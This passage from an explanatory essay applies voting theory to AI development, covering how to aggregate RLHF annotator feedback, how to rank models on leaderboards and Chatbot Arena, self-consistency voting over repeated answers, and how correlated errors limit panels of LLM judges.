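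Comparing the finished models is more relevant, because training can magnify small differences. If one half scores *b* 0.1 above *a* and the other scores it 0.1 below, then at *s* = 10 one model chooses *b* over *a* 73% of the time and the other 27%. One could give both models the same prompts and compare, for example, how often they refuse. Training also involves chance, so two models trained on the same annotators will differ somewhat. The analyst should measure that difference first and attribute only any difference beyond it to the change of annotators.

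Nobody seems to have published a run of this test. In slides for their 2026 ICLR talk, Berker and colleagues mention RLHF as a process that AbC could improve, but the results they list come from artificial ballots, peer review, elections and the Olympics.

The nearest evidence compares different kinds of annotator. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained experts and members of the public judged 209 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. The two groups agreed on 70% of the pairs and gave opposite verdicts on 4.5%, so in most of their disagreements one group saw a tie where the other saw a winner. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared majority judgments of whether content was harmful. Using only the more self-consistent annotators reversed the pooled verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less self-consistent ones, who were also more permissive, reversed it on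 11. Neither study trained models on random halves, but both suggest that the choice of annotators can matter.

### What a repeatable result would be worth

The case for the test is strongest where annotators are interchangeable judges of quality, for example when they judge whether a summary is accurate. If a different set of contractors would have produced a noticeably different model, the model that millions of people use depends on who happened to be hired. Developers have little reason not to change a formula if doing so reduces that dependence.

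It is weaker where annotators hold different values. In a 1,000-person version of the first five-annotator example, the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit still puts *b* first, and the version with majority verdicts still puts *a* first. As in other large electorates, both results are almost perfectly repeatable, so AbC gives no meaningful reason to prefer either. Yet the majority-verdict version gives 400 people their last choice, and would do so just as reliably with any similar panel.

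Still, repeatability and fairness to minorities need not conflict. If the two groups in the earlier example, whose directions are 170 degrees apart, have 22 and 18 annotators, a random even split might put 13 and 7 on one side and 9 and 11 on the other. About a third of even splits are at least this lopsided. The ordinary average follows the larger group on each side, so its two results disagree on 68% of pairs. The angular mean shifts only a little, and its results disagree on 19%. AbC would therefore choose the angular mean, which treats the smaller group better here. With a large and secure majority, both rules would be stable and the angular mean would lose its advantage in consistency.

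A biased sample is harder to deal with, because random halves of it share the bias. When Chooi and colleagues simulated only conservative voters, a language model that wrote a common-ground statement on abortion without information about the voters had an average critical epsilon of 0.28, worse than a random statement's 0.18. The model could have produced much the same statement every time. Giving the model descriptions of 20 of the voters lowered its average to 0.11, while veto by consumption, which used the voters' rankings, scored 0.001.

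Changing how people are recruited to give feedback is the better remedy. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing methods for selecting citizens' assemblies, or letting the people affected elect representatives to give feedback. A developer could recruit in one of these ways, keep only rules that respect unanimous preferences and give minorities some protection, and then run the split test on those rules. The developer could also train a separate model on each major group's feedback. If those models differ much more than models trained on random halves do, a more repeatable rule won't resolve the disagreement between the groups.

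## Choosing a rule for ranking AI models and combining AI judgments

Developers also combine judgments after training, when they rank models or merge several AI answers into one. When they rank models, the models are the alternatives, and each test or human user acts as a voter. When they merge answers, the possible answers are the alternatives, and the voters are AI systems or repeated samples from one system.

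### Tests as voters

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions for AI models, and a leaderboard ranks models by their benchmark results. Suppose a leaderboard compares models *a*, *b* and *c* on five benchmarks and later adds a weaker model, *d*.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Average | Borda without *d* | Borda with *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 81 | 75 | 90 | 60 | 40 | 69.2 | 7 | 10 |
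| *b* | 80 | 73 | 89 | 66 | 45 | 70.6 | 6 | 11 |
| *c* | 78 | 72 | 87 | 58 | 75 | 74.0 | 2 | 6 |
| *d* | 60 | 50 | 70 | 62 | 42 | 56.8 | – | 3 |

Model *c* has the best average because it is 30 points ahead on test 5, although it comes last of the original three on every other test. Without *d*, Borda puts *a* first. So does pairwise majority, since *a* beats *b* on three tests and *c* on four. When *d* is added, it ranks between *b* and *a* on tests 4 and 5, so *b* gains two Borda points relative to *a* and takes the lead. Pairwise majority still puts *a* first, because *d* doesn't affect the comparison between *a* and *b*, so the three methods now rank three different models first.

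Many leaderboards report a mean win rate, which is the share of rivals that a model beats on each test, averaged over the tests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that this gives the same ranking as Borda when there are no ties.

The effect of adding *d* also occurs on real leaderboards. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, and treated accuracy, speed and answer length as the voters. In world history, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than the 15 models already there, moved GPT-3.5 from below Claude 3 Opus to above it. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. Pairwise majority avoids these reversals, but it produced cycles in 51 subjects. The researchers were searching for these failures, and three measures this different are especially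 likely to conflict. A leaderboard based on accuracy alone may have far fewer failures.

The choice of rule doesn't matter if each voter is a single question that every model answers once, either correctly or incorrectly. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that Borda and Copeland both rank the models by accuracy in this case. Under Borda, every question puts the same number of points between a model that got it right and one that got it wrong. The rules can produce different rankings only when someone groups the questions into tests or lets each model answer several times.

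For the original three models in the table, the average score has a split distance of about 2.4 out of 3, and Borda has about 1.1. Under the average score, *c* comes first on whichever side has test 5 and last on the other. AbC therefore selects Borda, which ranks *a* first. This choice makes sense if the five tests are interchangeable samples of one ability. But if test 5 alone measures, say, whether a model refuses dangerous requests, the disagreement between the sides is a reason to report that test separately.

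Borda can also make cheating harder. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and their co-authors calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to bring it to the top of the ranking. On a suite of 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under the mean win rate (Borda), 13 under the average score and 12 under pairwise majority. But Borda is vulnerable to clones. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, cite work showing that a developer can raise a model's win rate by entering many slightly weaker versions of it.

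### How far leaderboards move

On Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The votes are then turned into a ranking by fitting a Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues searched several such leaderboards for votes whose removal would change the leader, then refitted the scores without those votes to confirm that the leader changed.

| Leaderboard | Human votes | Removals that change the leader |
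|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, models ranked 43rd and 45th beat one version of GPT-4. Bradley-Terry gives such upsets a lot of weight, and removing these two moved that version above another version of GPT-4. The MT-Bench ranking was much more robust, perhaps because experts judged the answers to 80 carefully written questions.

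These are worst cases. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that reversing three well-chosen votes also changes the leader on Chatbot Arena, but that up to 30 random changes barely move the overall ranking. Changes large enough to separate the two models' confidence intervals took 13 times as many votes on average. The fragility therefore comes mostly from a near-tie between two models, which the leaderboard could report as a near-tie.

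The ordinary split distance would hide this near-tie. Random halves of the Chatbot Arena votes would probably put the top two models in opposite orders on most splits, but that adds at most one point out of 2,016, the number of pairs among the 64 models. For anyone who cares mainly about first place, 0-1 loss is the better choice.

Changing the questions has a similar effect. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rescored models on only the questions that behaved most alike across model families. The new rankings had a correlation of 0.900 to 0.948 with the old ones, so roughly 3% to 5% of pairs of models changed order. They warn against trusting a lead of less than one point without evidence that it survives such changes.

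Some leaderboards are stable even with little data. *Safety-Flag* (2026) ranked five content moderation models on seven benchmarks. Cutting each benchmark from 200 items to 50 left the order unchanged in 92% of random draws, and cutting to 100 items never changed it. A leaderboard can also publish how stable its ranks are. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) uses the bootstrap to estimate the probability that each model would hold each rank on a fresh set of tasks.

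### Dropping annotators

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) makes stability an explicit goal when people grade the models' responses. The usual method takes the majority grade for each response and averages these grades for each model. *STABLEVAL* defines a method's stability as the average correlation between the ranking it produces from all the annotators and the rankings it produces from random subsets of them. Each subset's grades are also part of the full set, so this test is easier to satisfy than AbC's, which compares two separate halves.

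The paper's first proposition states that majority voting has stability below 1 whenever a single vote decides the grade of at least one response, because dropping that annotator can change the grade. But the proof sketch works only if the models' scores are also close enough for the change to reverse their order, a condition missing from the proposition. On MT-Bench, the top two models' average scores under majority voting are 0.791 and 0.781. Each model has 160 responses, so changing two of the top model's grades from correct to incorrect is enough to swap them.

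STABLEVAL avoids jumps between grades. It estimates how often each annotator gives each grade to responses of each true quality, then uses those rates to calculate how likely each response is to be incorrect, partly correct or correct. A response that is probably correct earns most of a point. The table shows the average standard deviation of a model's rank across random subsets of annotators.

| Data | Annotators | Systems ranked | Majority vote | STABLEVAL |
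|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (general questions) | 65 | 6 | 0.259 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse in conversations) | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS (accuracy of summaries) | 169 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 2 | 6 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

ConvAbuse shows why the missing condition matters. Annotators disagreed on about a fifth of its responses, but the two systems' scores were so far apart that their ranking was the same in every sampled subset.

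The improvement on MT-Bench is modest. Both methods rank the six models identically when all the annotators are included. Bonagiri and colleagues used only ten repetitions per setting, so some of the gap may be luck. On MSLR, which has 39 responses, two annotators were too few to estimate anyone's habits well, and majority voting was steadier. By this measure, a group would choose STABLEVAL for MT-Bench, majority voting for MSLR and either for the other two. STABLEVAL also assumes that annotators err independently, which is a poor assumption for AI judges.

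### Voting over repeated answers

A popular way to get better answers from a language model is to ask the same question several times and return the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. This is plurality voting, with each response counted as a vote. Whether it works depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, consider 20 stored responses, of which eight give the right answer. In a vote among nine of these chosen at random, the right answer wins 97.8% of the time if the wrong answers all differ, but only 20.5% of the time if they are all the same.

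Taking more samples can therefore lower accuracy. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a vote among 64 samples is almost always wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems tested. Training models to reason at length may make this problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off, using 74,944 samples. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on.

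Several groups have tried replacing plurality with a rule that uses more information. In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2025), each of eight samples ranks the possible answers. One of the three ranked rules is a positional scoring rule that gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The table shows three small models' average accuracy on six sets of questions.

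| Model | Plurality of single answers | Instant runoff | Borda | 1, 1/2, 1/3, … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 62.5% | 65.2% | 64.7% | 65.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | 60.1% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 65.1% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 51.7% | 54.6% | 53.9% | 54.3% |

All three ranked rules beat plurality by two to five points but differ by about one point at most, so asking for rankings matters more here than which ranked rule is used. Part of the gain may come from the prompt, since a model that has to rank the options must consider each of them before it answers. Counting only the first choices on the ranked ballots would separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the voting rule.

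An alternative is to give one voter more power. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (2024) let one model see all the ballots and decide alone. This took more computation than ordinary voting and did no better than the ranked rules. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) had an AI judge rank eight candidate answers to each of 16,278 questions. The judge's top choice was right 69.0% of the time, 5.2 percentage points more than majority voting. The judge picked many right answers that only a minority of the candidates gave, but it also rejected some right majority answers.

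Extra information helps only if its source is useful. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of models, benchmarks and ways of weighting each sample by the model's own confidence, and none reliably beat plain majority voting. A stronger model can correct a weaker one, but *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that this has no clear advantage over using the stronger model alone.

### Ten judges with one opinion

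Developers often use language models as judges of other models' answers, and they may combine several judges in the hope that their errors cancel out. The errors cancel only if the judges make different ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth with a formula from survey sampling,

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. If *r* is 0, the panel is worth *k* votes, and if *r* is 1, it is worth one.

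Repeated samples of a single judge come close to the second case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between samples from the same Qwen3 model. On one set of deliberately difficult comparisons, the smallest version was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

Such a panel looks excellent when it is split in half and the halves are compared. Suppose ten near-identical judges compare pairs of answers. On 95% of pairs they all give the same verdict, which is right 70% of the time. On the other 5% they judge independently, each with a 70% chance of being right. The correlation between their errors is then 0.95, so by Kohli's formula the ten judges are worth 1.05 votes. The table compares them with ten fully independent judges who are also each right 70% of the time. Each panel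 is split into two groups of five.

| Panel | Halves disagree | Full panel is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ten near-identical judges | 1.4% of pairs | 29% of pairs |
| Ten independent judges | 27% of pairs | 10% of pairs |

The panel of near-identical judges has about a twentieth of the other panel's split distance but nearly three times its error rate, so anyone who chose by consistency would choose the worse panel.

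AbC compares rules on one panel, so exactly this choice wouldn't arise, but copies can still distort its result. Suppose seven of ten judges are copies of one model and prefer answer *x*, while three unrelated models prefer *y*. With one vote per judge, *x* wins by 7 to 3. With one vote per model, *y* wins by 3 to 1. If we split the judges into two groups of five, one vote per judge elects *x* in both groups in five-sixths of splits, and its average split distance is 0.17. One vote per model never elects the same winner in both groups, because the three unrelated models can't be a majority in each, and its average distance is 0.58. AbC would therefore select one vote per judge, which lets the copies outvote the other models.

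### Remedies and the evidence for them

The easiest remedy is to merge all samples from one model into a single ballot before running AbC, so that the number of copies doesn't affect the result. Repeated readings of one chain of reasoning call for the same caution. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) points out that these readings share most of their history, so their agreement shows only that the model has not changed its answer.

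A developer can also split the judges by family, with all the models from one company on the same side. In the example with seven copies, this would put the copies on one side and the three other models on the other. This split catches errors peculiar to one family, but Kohli's results suggest that different families share many errors. Across his nine judges from seven families, the average error correlation was 0.39 on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs all crossed family lines. Since each judge was wrong about a third of the time, this correlation means that when one judge errs, a judge from a different company also errs nearly 60% of the time.

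Kohli's nine judges were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same questions. Yang and colleagues also found that mixed panels did worse than they would have if their judges had erred independently.

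Changing the voting rule helps very little. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and, as STABLEVAL does, estimating each judge's habits. The more stable of these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. A group that has measured a high error correlation should look for different judges rather than a better rule.

Human judgments are the more promising check, because they can reveal errors that all the models share. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to four to six independent votes on the same kinds of question, though the exact figure is uncertain because he pooled the labels and treated the people as interchangeable. The check can be small, since his estimate of a panel's effective votes stabilized after about 200 labelled questions. Yang and colleagues showed that the measured correlation also helps predict a panel's accuracy. On the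 difficult comparisons, a formula that assumed independent votes was typically off by 7.8 percentage points, while one that included the correlation was off by 0.8.

A developer who has labels may find that a single judge is enough. On a second set of sentence questions, Kohli's best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the full panel 77.7%. The developer should confirm the choice of judge on fresh labels. If the task is a matter of taste, such as which model writes better stories, the labels need to come from the people who will use the ranking.
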